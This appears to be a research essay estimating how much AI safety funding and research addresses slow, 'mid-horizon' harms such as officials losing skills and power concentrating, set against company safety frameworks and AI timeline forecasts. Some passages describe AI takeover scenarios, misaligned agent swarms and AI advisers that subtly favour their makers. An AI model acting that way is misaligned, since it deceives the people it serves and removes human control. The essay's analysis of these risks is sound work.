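The Freedom Track is a poor guide to the trend. Its total rose from about $3.4 million in 2024 to $14 million in 2025 and $31 million in 2026, but most of the increase went to work that neither count includes. The latest rise also owes a lot to Dustin Moskovitz, a new donor who contributed $29 million to the 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn's $34.1 million was almost the same as the total he funded in 2025.

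### What the count could be missing

The table's largest possible error comes from excluding the roughly $1.45 billion that Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Astralis together expect to give this year. If 1% of that money went to work on delegation or weakened institutions, the high strict estimate would more than double, to 1.3% of all AI safety philanthropy. If 5% went to subjects in the broad count, the high broad estimate would reach about 6%. That is plausible, since Manifund notes that Macroscopic gives to "reason & democracy" as well as to AI safety.

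Some grant decisions also aren't public yet. Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which donors share evaluators, expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, but it hadn't named the recipients by 1 November. If a tenth of that went to groups like ACS, the strict count would rise by $4.5 million, which is more than the total from all sources other than Longview.

Published categories are too broad to correct such errors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, puts about $29 million of that year's round under AI. That total includes grants to both ACS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so we can't tell from it how much went to slow risks.

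Money for democracy in general could be a larger omission from the broad count. Besides joint efforts such as Humanity AI, many donors support courts, elections and local newspapers without mentioning AI. Reynolds and Salas-Castro (2026), in *The Power of Freedom Philanthropy*, complain that less than 1% of philanthropy goes to democratic freedoms. But 1% of the $617 billion that American charities received in 2025 would be about $6 billion, more than three times everything AI safety funders expect to give. If only a hundredth of that helped institutions cope with AI, it would exceed the entire broad count. For example, a legal aid group that hired more lawyers could reduce the number of muddled lawsuits that people write with chatbots and bring to court, even if its donors had never thought about AI.

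Such grants would help the ministry less. Donors who fund democracy work don't usually pay for civil servants to keep up their skills, so the ministry would have to use its own budget. Keeping ten caseworkers assessing claims without software, at $80,000 each, would cost $800,000 a year, slightly more than ACS received in 2025. The ministry would be spending that money to prevent a mid-horizon risk, but its accounts would list it as salaries.

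## What do research agendas and safety rules cover?

The safety rules that AI companies write for themselves mostly concern the dangerous abilities of individual models, and AI safety researchers rarely study how officials lose the ability to check software. People in medicine, psychology, law and public administration do study such problems, but they usually don't call their work AI safety, so counting safety papers makes the gap look wider than it is.

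Grant totals don't measure how much research exists, because funding and publications don't rise together. A subject with little grant money could still have many researchers. Researchers now publish hundreds of papers a year on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, although donors have earmarked few grants for it. Companies presumably pay for much of that work. In AI governance, funding rose before publications did.

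### What safety researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* has the largest of the recent counts, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one main field. Safety's share rose from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (nearly 1,300) in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

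The study's narrow definition of safety produces part of that contrast. It gave each paper only one label, so a paper on how software harmed benefit claimants would normally count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The 11% is therefore good evidence that work labelled "safety" is mostly about models, but poor evidence that few people study social harm.

More tellingly, the study also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark. A benchmark can show whether software assesses a disability claim correctly, but finding out whether caseworkers can still do so requires testing the caseworkers, preferably more than once over several years.

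Like mid-horizon risks, race is largely missing from this literature. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, and none makes it the main subject. Research on race is concentrated in three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers in the sample but 55% of those that focused on race.

The ethics literature may also be the better place to look for work on delegation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the vocabulary of ethics and safety papers and found that concern about algorithmic management, in which software directs employees, appeared almost exclusively in ethics papers. Ethics researchers also wrote much more about AI's current and near-term effects on labour. Only safety papers used words for catastrophic risk.

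### Research on AI in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies and universities publish about generative AI once people are using it. Its sample has 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 concern safety or reliability. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and effects. They also split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which reduces the totals to 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

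| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These subjects account for 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use, but their percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Going by the other percentages they report, these subjects make up roughly a sixth of the safety and reliability papers, which is still low for subjects that have already led to lawsuits.

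Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. The table partly supports the commercial explanation. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on factual and coding errors, which put customers off, and about a third as much on misinformation. But universities don't sell chatbots, and their overall share was only two percentage points higher, so something else must also be keeping academics away.

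Lack of data is a likely reason. Companies hold the records of what users ask and what goes wrong, and outsiders mostly have to rely on press reports and a few collections of chat logs. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of these records, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand the rest. This would help with many questions about chatbots. In the welfare ministry's case, a developer's logs would show what the software recommended, but only the ministry could find out whether the official who approved the recommendation could have recognised a mistake.

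A study of the ministry would probably not have appeared in the table anyway, because none of the search terms refers to welfare offices, courts or loss of skill. The sample also includes only papers whose titles or abstracts contain terms such as "language model" or "transformer", so it leaves out most research on the simpler scoring software that many agencies use.

The sample also ends before Anthropic's 2026 studies of disempowerment in chatbot conversations and of how people supervise its agents. Both studies relied on the company's own records, which supports the point about access.

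### Ten papers in 18,000

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) come closest to a direct count of research on lost expertise. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for terms related to several kinds of harm. About 18,000 papers appeared in 2025, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from letting a machine do the work.

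Chalkidis and Søgaard count about 12% of papers as safety research, nearly double the 6.4% in *Whose Safety?* for the same year, although the two samples share most of their conferences. They include discrimination, misinformation and factual errors under safety, while *Whose Safety?* mostly doesn't. Changing the definition can roughly halve or double the size of the field. No reasonable definition would raise the number of papers on deskilling from zero to many, though a keyword search could miss papers that use terms such as "overreliance" or "automation bias" instead.

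They also searched the technical reports and similar documents for seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination was a concern from the start, and cybersecurity and weapons gained attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction were hardly mentioned.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for this pattern, and say that the list is heavily based on their own perception:

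- **Regulation.** Companies work first on harms that the law already covers.
- **Profit.** Customers want accurate, inoffensive answers. Nobody makes money by persuading people to use a product less.
- **Visibility.** A violent image or a slur is there on the screen, while a decline in someone's reasoning is hard to detect early.
- **Ease of progress.** Researchers need publishable results, and labelled examples of toxic text make those easier to get than a study that follows people across many conversations.
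- **Dependence on industry.** Companies have the computers and much of the talent, so academics tend to study whatever companies are studying.

The third and fourth reasons match the measurement problem that Li and colleagues described. They also explain why toxic text has attracted a large research effort, since a test for it is easy to build. Ranking risks by their worst case doesn't explain that effort, because toxic text isn't an extreme risk. If ease of testing does attract researchers, a cheap and reliable test of whether officials can still catch errors might attract more of them than another warning about what happens when officials can't.

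### The same problems under other names

*Brainrot* reviews studies on over-reliance and cognitive decline, though the leading AI conferences published hardly any of them. One such study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), appeared in a medical journal. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

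This was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, it measured how well experienced staff perform with the software off, which is what the ministry would need to know, yet no count of AI safety papers would include it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators of automated plants have to take over when something goes wrong, but they lose the skills to do so because they rarely have to. The most reliable systems may therefore require the largest investment in training. The same applies to an office whose software has improved so much that hardly anyone needs to review it.

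The public administration paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examined Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials there had once judged individual cases, but software came to settle most of them. Discretion, and with it effective authority, passed from caseworkers to the people who designed the system, although no machine learning was involved.

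Some of the evidence in the dispute over gradual disempowerment comes from other disciplines. Political scientists developed the theory of rentier states, economists measure labour's share of national income, and legal scholars documented the rise in lawsuits without lawyers. Hardly any of this work would turn up in a search for "AI safety", and most of it wouldn't turn up in a search for "gradual disempowerment" either.

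This literature counts against part of the explanation based on academic disciplines, which predicted that specialists would do little work before there were data. The colonoscopy study fits that prediction, since the doctors' detection rate had already fallen when the researchers measured it. Bainbridge's work fits less well, because she described the danger from within one discipline long before anyone could have studied today's AI.

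Older research can't answer every question about AI. A traffic-fines system applies fixed rules that an outsider can read, but nobody can read the rules a language model follows. The operators Bainbridge described worked in separate plants, so if those at one plant lost their skills, those at others might still have kept theirs. A general-purpose model could affect hospitals, courts and ministries in the same few years. Someone still has to work out which old findings apply to AI, but that is a smaller job than starting from nothing.

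### How many people work on this?

A headcount of people who study gradual disempowerment would run into the same problem of names, but the grant estimates give a rough idea of scale. If one researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the $1.0 million to $10.1 million that funders are putting into mid-horizon work on the strict definition in 2026 would pay for between five and 50 people. That leaves out professors whose universities pay their salaries, employees of AI companies, and everyone who studies automation in hospitals or government offices without a grant for AI safety. Including them would certainly make the number of people with relevant expertise much higher, but it may not add many who would describe gradual disempowerment as their main subject.

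Projects in training programmes give an earlier view of where the field is heading than papers do, because a fellow's project this year may be a paper next year. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentors that four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) listed publicly and labelled each by theme. Garg sees a fellowship project as a bet, because senior researchers are committing their time to what they think newcomers ought to learn.

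The programmes have room for unfamiliar subjects. SPAR, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and described the round as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far. It also widened its scope to any project related to making transformative AI go well. Three projects on hollow oversight would have made up over 2% of the round. Mid-horizon work gets a smaller share of AI safety grants, even on the most generous count.

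But the projects are part-time and last three months, which is too short to observe a decline in caseworkers' skills. Programmes like this suit the first step of such research much better than the rest of it. A fellow could design a test that mixes known errors into officials' files, or try it once in one office, and leave the repeat measurements to somebody with a longer contract.

### What companies and governments watch for

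If Chalkidis and Søgaard are right that companies focus first on what regulators require, gaps in the rules will become gaps in research. *Whose Safety?* describes a similar process for companies' voluntary rules. A company's framework determines which tests it builds, and those tests affect which research others can fund and publish.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A typical framework sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The company tests each new model, and if one reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, developing it further.

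According to *Whose Safety?*, the frameworks have different names but focus on the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions are Nvidia's, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. Cohere's approach is more promising for mid-horizon risks because these can arise from ordinary use, as when a ministry gradually stops checking its software.

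Persuasion is an example of a social harm that fits this format awkwardly. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it as a category and said it would deal with it through other policies. The categories it still tracked were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's thresholds at the time concerned weapons and the automation of AI research. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The companies had similar models and much the same evidence, but they disagreed about whether a threshold was the right tool.

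Governments use somewhat broader lists. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) are also on the companies' lists, and the fourth is harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company could use that clause to examine lost expertise or weakened courts, but it could also reasonably spend nearly all its effort on the four named risks.

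The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* goes further, discussing effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks, alongside misuse and malfunctions. Britain's AI Security Institute included societal resilience and human influence in the research agenda it published in spring 2025, although dropping "Safety" from its name that February had suggested a narrower focus. Mid-horizon risks therefore appear in official surveys and research plans, but they are mostly missing from the lists of what a company must measure and what it must do about the results.

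*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the clearest sign of change. It sorts research into four areas: risk assessment, safe system design, monitoring and intervention, and societal resilience. Societal resilience has a separate section for the first time because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased over the previous year. The paper calls for society to monitor, prepare and respond "at an ecosystem level", rather than one product at a time.

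That reason for the change fits the prediction that attention follows visible incidents, and it also affects what the section is likely to cover. Resilience here means preparing society's systems for failures and misuse. The ministry's software doesn't fail for years, and nobody misuses it. A resilience programme could easily prepare the ministry well for a cyberattack without ever checking how many of its staff can assess a claim.

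### Forty safe purchases

Better tests of models wouldn't close this gap, because some harms depend on how many organisations use AI and what they give up when they adopt it. Suppose a country has 40 benefit offices, each with 25 experts who can assess a claim without software, and it needs at least 300 of these 1,000 experts to train newcomers and check the software. One after another, the offices buy a model that has passed every safety test, and each lets 20 experts go, which leaves the country with 200, fewer than it needs.

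experts left after *n* purchases = 1,000 − 20*n*

After 35 purchases the country has exactly 300 experts, and the 36th takes it below the minimum. That purchase is otherwise no different from the first. The office buys the same model, with the same test results, and removes only 2% of the original pool. Each office can also reasonably expect to borrow experts from the others if something goes wrong, until too many offices have cut their own experts with the same expectation.

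A stricter test might make the problem worse, since an office that trusts the software more will feel safer cutting staff. Asking the developer to watch for the problem wouldn't help either if the offices had bought from five companies and none of them could see the total. A rule that every office keep eight experts would work, because it would leave 320 experts, but nobody could derive that staffing rule from facts about the model.

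The surges in arXiv submissions and federal court filings follow the same pattern. A chatbot that helps someone write one paper or one legal complaint has no dangerous ability, so testing it would not have shown how many papers and complaints were to come.

It still makes sense to set thresholds for weapons and examine each model before release, because one person with a sufficiently capable model might be enough to cause a disaster. Companies could also add measures of scale to their frameworks. For example, a developer knows roughly how many public agencies use its model to decide claims, and could treat the hundredth agency differently from the first, though it wouldn't know how many caseworkers the agencies had kept.

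Laws on the use of AI come closer. The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the code of practice, classes software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits as high-risk. Organisations that use it must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and the system's design must help those people stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties address the ministry's problem almost directly, because a ministry with nobody left who could assess a claim would struggle to show that its overseers were competent. The EU has moved to postpone the duties.

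So safety rules cover more than sudden failures. The Act's weakness is that it applies to one organisation and one system at a time. Each of the 40 offices would comply, because each still has five experts to put in charge of oversight, but the country has only 200 experts and needs 300. Detecting the shortage would require counting experts across all the offices. A national statistics agency or audit office could do this by adding one question to an annual survey, asking each office how many of its staff had assessed a claim that year without first seeing the software's recommendation.

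## Could it be right to give these risks less?

Low spending on mid-horizon risks is a mistake only if an extra dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. The welfare ministry's problem, for example, might be serious but impossible to fix, or someone without AI safety funding might be about to fix it. In either case, donors could be right to spend little on it.

### What an extra dollar buys

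According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good an extra dollar does depends on the problem's scale, its tractability and how much people already spend on it. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. The organisation used to score tractability by qualitative judgement. It says the newer definition makes the mathematics clean, though the scores are still hard to assign.

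80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem. Suppose that raising spending from $10 million to $20 million solves 5% of a problem. The next 5% then costs $20 million, and the 5% after that costs $40 million. The value of an extra dollar therefore falls in proportion to what people already spend:

value of an extra dollar ∝ scale × tractability ÷ current spending

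| Problem | Scale | Tractability | Current spending | Value of an extra $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 1 | $1,000M | 0.01 |
| Small | 2 | 1 | $50M | 0.04 |
| Small and harder | 2 | 0.2 | $50M | 0.008 |

Money spent on the small problem does four times as much good as money spent on the other if both are equally tractable, but it does less good if the small problem is less than a quarter as tractable.

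On the strict count, funders are putting at most about $10 million into mid-horizon risks in 2026, compared with $1,850 million into AI safety as a whole. By this formula, an extra dollar does more good on mid-horizon risks unless their scale multiplied by their tractability is less than 1/185 of the figure for AI safety. If they were a tenth as large, they could be 18 times less tractable and an extra dollar would still do about as much good. Unlabelled grants from the largest funders could bring the ratio down from 185 to about 75, which is still a large advantage for mid-horizon risks.

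But the formula is least reliable for fields this small. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns for a field with many separate problems, where some are thousands of times harder than others and the hard ones aren't systematically more valuable. In one simulation, people work simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Raising total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the value of an extra unit to about a quarter of what it was, close to the fifth that the formula predicts. But Cotton-Barratt warns that the formula can fail at the beginning or end of a field. Taken literally, it gives almost infinite value to the first dollar spent on any problem that is even slightly tractable.

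Returns may also not diminish much in the larger field. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of 80,000 Hours' method, points out that some problems, such as eliminating an infectious disease, yield almost no benefit until they are fully solved. Each dollar spent toward the solution is worth about the same. The critique suggests that making advanced AI safe could be such a problem. If so, the $1,850 million that funders already give is no reason to think the next million would achieve little.

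How neglected a problem looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so that malaria looks more pressing than global health. The ratio of 185 compares a narrow slice of work with a whole field, and a little-studied area of alignment research might look just as neglected. The estimates of scale and spending must also refer to the same problem. If the scale includes all the damage AI might do to courts and ministries, the spending must include the work of people who already look after those institutions.

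So the ratio is a starting point, and the strength of an argument for spending less on mid-horizon risks depends on how large a discount it justifies.

### If powerful AI arrives first

Keeping caseworkers in practice for 2031 would achieve little if AI took over in 2030. How much weight this argument deserves depends on when AI could become capable of taking over, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

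The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from trends such as how much AI speeds up programmers. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* cites Metaculus, a website that combines hundreds of people's forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January.

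| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Artificial general intelligence | In about five years |
| AI Futures Project's extrapolations | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
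| Amodei | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2027 or 2028 |

The dates of 2050 and 2047 are medians that assume the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, or roughly 20% overall. The chance that it arrives by 2034 is lower. In earlier results from the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings.

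Definitions explain part of the difference. The panel's milestone requires AI to do nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and it counts only once most of the panel agrees that it has happened. Replacing programmers at one company is much easier. But one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks AI that matched top experts at nearly all mental work would probably follow within five years, so the disagreement is also about timing.

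Both sides have had trouble with near-term predictions. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. On the other hand, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the programming milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group also assumes that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a government slowdown would mean later dates.

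A funder can discount the slow risks by the probability that very advanced AI will make them irrelevant, without deciding who is right. A 50% chance halves their scale, and a 90% chance divides it by ten. Neither discount is close to offsetting a 185-fold difference in spending. The funder would have to be more than 99% sure for timelines alone to offset it, or about 95% sure if the slow risks were also a tenth as large to begin with. Short timelines also make work on takeover more urgent, which lowers these thresholds somewhat.

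Short timelines place futurists' funding within the mid-horizon window, but most of that money goes to work on takeover, as two recent proposals show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If a slowdown gained a year or two, Amodei would use the time to advance alignment, and mentioned public deliberation as a further benefit.

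In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland thinks the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know how to build it safely. Lifland estimates that having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. An extra two months could also help the ministry, but only if somebody used them to train caseworkers.

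The two kinds of work overlap. Amodei's plan needs outside evaluators who can tell whether a company is keeping its promises, and governments that can negotiate and verify an international agreement. A government that had lost its own experts would be worse at negotiating and verifying. If takeover is close, the best mid-horizon work may be whatever keeps the officials responsible for those tasks competent. That is a reason to fund different mid-horizon projects rather than none.

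### Waiting for better AI

Even people who expect the slow problems to be serious might want to postpone work on them. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours lists the view that these problems will be "solved by default", because advanced AI systems will help with them if humanity avoids AI's other dangers. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might do well to buy AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself.

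A donor could apply this reasoning to the courts or the ministry. Suppose $1 million pays for five years of a researcher's time today, but in 2030 it will pay for AI work worth 25 such years. Waiting makes the money go five times as far, provided it isn't too late to use it:

benefit of waiting = improvement in what money buys × chance that it isn't too late

If waiting would improve the work fivefold, it is better to wait unless the chance of being too late is above 80%. This is a strong case for delaying a good deal of research. For example, an AI system in 2030 might design a better way for courts to sort lawsuits than any team could today, and courts could still use it then.

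Other work has to be done by a certain time. If nobody measures how well caseworkers assess claims without software in 2027, no AI system can go back and measure it in 2030. The Polish colonoscopy study could detect a decline only because there were results from before the software was introduced. However much AI improves, waiting isn't worthwhile for baseline measurements like these, because they would certainly come too late.

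Later AI systems might rebuild a lost skill, for instance by teaching new caseworkers from old files and court rulings. That would make the ministry's loss less permanent than it looks. But the lessons would need checking, and by then nobody at the ministry would know enough to check them.

People may also not get honest help from AI. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, describes how people could come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. A company might train them to do this on purpose, or the bias might arise because nobody had thought about the incentives in training. Events could also move so fast that only people with the best systems understood them. Waiting for better AI is therefore safer for a donor who will have access to it than for the citizens the donor wants to help.

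### When nobody knows what to fund

80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about how likely the various gradual disempowerment scenarios are, and finds them hard to separate from the risk that AI will seek power. It says the best remedies are unclear and that there might not be any good ones. It mainly recommends more research, with some people working on the problem.

Hadshar is more confident that power concentration matters, and 80,000 Hours ranks it among the world's most pressing problems. Yet the profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about whether the main danger was a deliberate seizure of power, economic forces or damage to people's understanding of events. Hadshar says the last is the least studied, and calls some of the specific arguments about harm "brittle".

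Badly planned work could even do harm. Publicity about how a small group might seize power could give somebody the idea, or lead rivals to try because each fears the other will move first. Stronger government control of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials to do so. These are good reasons for caution about detailed studies of coups, but they hardly apply to a test of whether caseworkers notice mistakes.

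There are also many things to try. Longview Philanthropy's call describes 12 areas with example projects, and 80,000 Hours repeats proposals by Kulveit and colleagues that include measuring how much influence people and AI systems have, requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue progressively. A list of ideas isn't evidence that any of them works. Hadshar says nobody knows what works on power concentration because so few people have tried anything.

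The usual response to that situation is to run small trials. Suppose donors expect to spend $50 million on weakened institutions in the early 2030s, and a $1 million trial today has a one-in-five chance of making that money 50% more effective. The expected gain is worth $5 million, even though the trial will probably find nothing useful. *Against neglectedness* similarly argues that early groundwork can raise the value of later work in a field, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

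Ignorance is therefore a much better reason to oppose a quick $500 million programme than to oppose 20 trials at $500,000 each. The trials would cost $10 million in total, enough to double mid-horizon spending even on the highest strict estimate.

### Damage that people could repair

80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if future generations count too, because civilisation could recover from the first. By the same reasoning, a badly run welfare system is far less bad than extinction, since a later government can repair it.

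This argument is strong for people who give future generations a lot of weight. Others have to compare the cost of repair with the cost of prevention, and a recoverable harm can still be well worth preventing. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrong decisions cost disabled claimants $100 million a year and the ministry needs ten years to rebuild its expertise, for a total loss of $1 billion. Keeping ten caseworkers in practice for ten years would cost $8 million, at $800,000 a year for all ten. That spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.8 percentage points.

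Some mid-horizon harms might also be permanent. Longview observes that authoritarian rule can end when leaders die, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel. Hadshar explains how AI could stop each of these from ending it. An AI-run government could go on enforcing a dead leader's values. A state that dominated the whole world would have no foreign rivals. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue.

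That version of lock-in needs far more capable AI than the ministry's software, and it may never happen. Hadshar accepts that AI might turn out less powerful than expected, or that existing laws might be enough to spread its benefits. 80,000 Hours adds that some futures in which people have little power could be happy ones. It worries about a handover that people didn't intend and wouldn't endorse.

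There is a better reason to doubt that societies will recover easily from the slower risks. Societies repair mistakes through courts, audit offices, researchers and officials who notice that something is wrong, and mid-horizon risks would weaken these same people and institutions. A country can send auditors into one failing ministry, but if the auditors have also come to rely on AI software, the country may take years to discover that it needs to recover.

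### Problems that other people already work on

People other than AI safety donors also care about courts, monopolies and abuse of power. Hadshar acknowledges that many people in governments, law, universities and civil society work against the concentration of power in general, though only a few dozen focus on the extreme form that AI could bring. Longview says most of its 12 areas already have active research communities. People who have power today, including voters, will also try to keep it, and Jedlička similarly expects society to resist.

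Under 80,000 Hours' method for handling such indirect effort, a funder can count only direct spending, as long as they lower their estimate of tractability to reflect what others have already tried. For example, few people work directly on preventing ageing, but a great deal of medical research contributes to it and probably accounts for most of the progress.

The largest discount could come from the work that ordinary politics and scholarship would do anyway. Suppose they would solve 95% of the problem, leaving a twentieth for new money to address. If mid-horizon risks are also a tenth as large as the risks that AI safety covers, the two discounts multiply to 1/200, just below the 1/185 at which low spending becomes the right choice. Someone with reasonable views could therefore look at the grant totals and conclude that donors are spending about the right amount.

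The 95% figure might be plausible for overload, since arXiv has adapted without help from AI safety donors and judges have good reason to deal with a flood of lawsuits in their own courts. It seems much too high for lost expertise, because claimants and voters can't press for a remedy to a problem nobody has noticed.

The figure also depends on the speed of change. In Hadshar's illustrative scenario, an American company automates AI research in 2029, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, and by 2035 a few executives control what nearly everyone else learns about events. The United States would hold only one presidential election in that period, in 2032. Political institutions might well have handled the same changes if they had been spread over 40 years. Hadshar accepts that society could adjust in time, but sees "a real risk that we don't have enough time to adapt."

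### What can wait and what can't

Since the arguments for delay depend so much on lock-in, they apply to some kinds of work and not others.

| Work | When it becomes too late | Can it wait for better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how well staff work without software | Once they have come to rely on the software | No |
| Training successors to human experts | When the last experts leave | Only until then |
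| Limiting extreme power | When the people it would limit can block it | Unclear |
| Redesigning how courts and archives handle submissions | Probably never | Yes, though users suffer the delays |

Institutions also need time to act on what they learn. If the ministry needs a year to get money approved and two years to train successors, it has to request the money in 2026 to be ready before its last experts leave in 2029. A perfect training plan produced by an AI system in 2028 would come too late, even though 2028 is early by most forecasters' standards.

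Limits on power have a similar schedule. If a law takes three years and Longview is right that hard-to-reverse steps could come by about 2031, legislators would have to start by 2028. That deadline would hold even if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, because a government could use much weaker AI to watch its opponents or replace officials who might refuse an order.

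The most urgent item in the table is also one of the cheapest. A ministry could give 50 caseworkers 40 old claims each, without the software's recommendations, and compare their answers with decisions that were upheld on appeal. At half an hour a claim, the test would take 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time.
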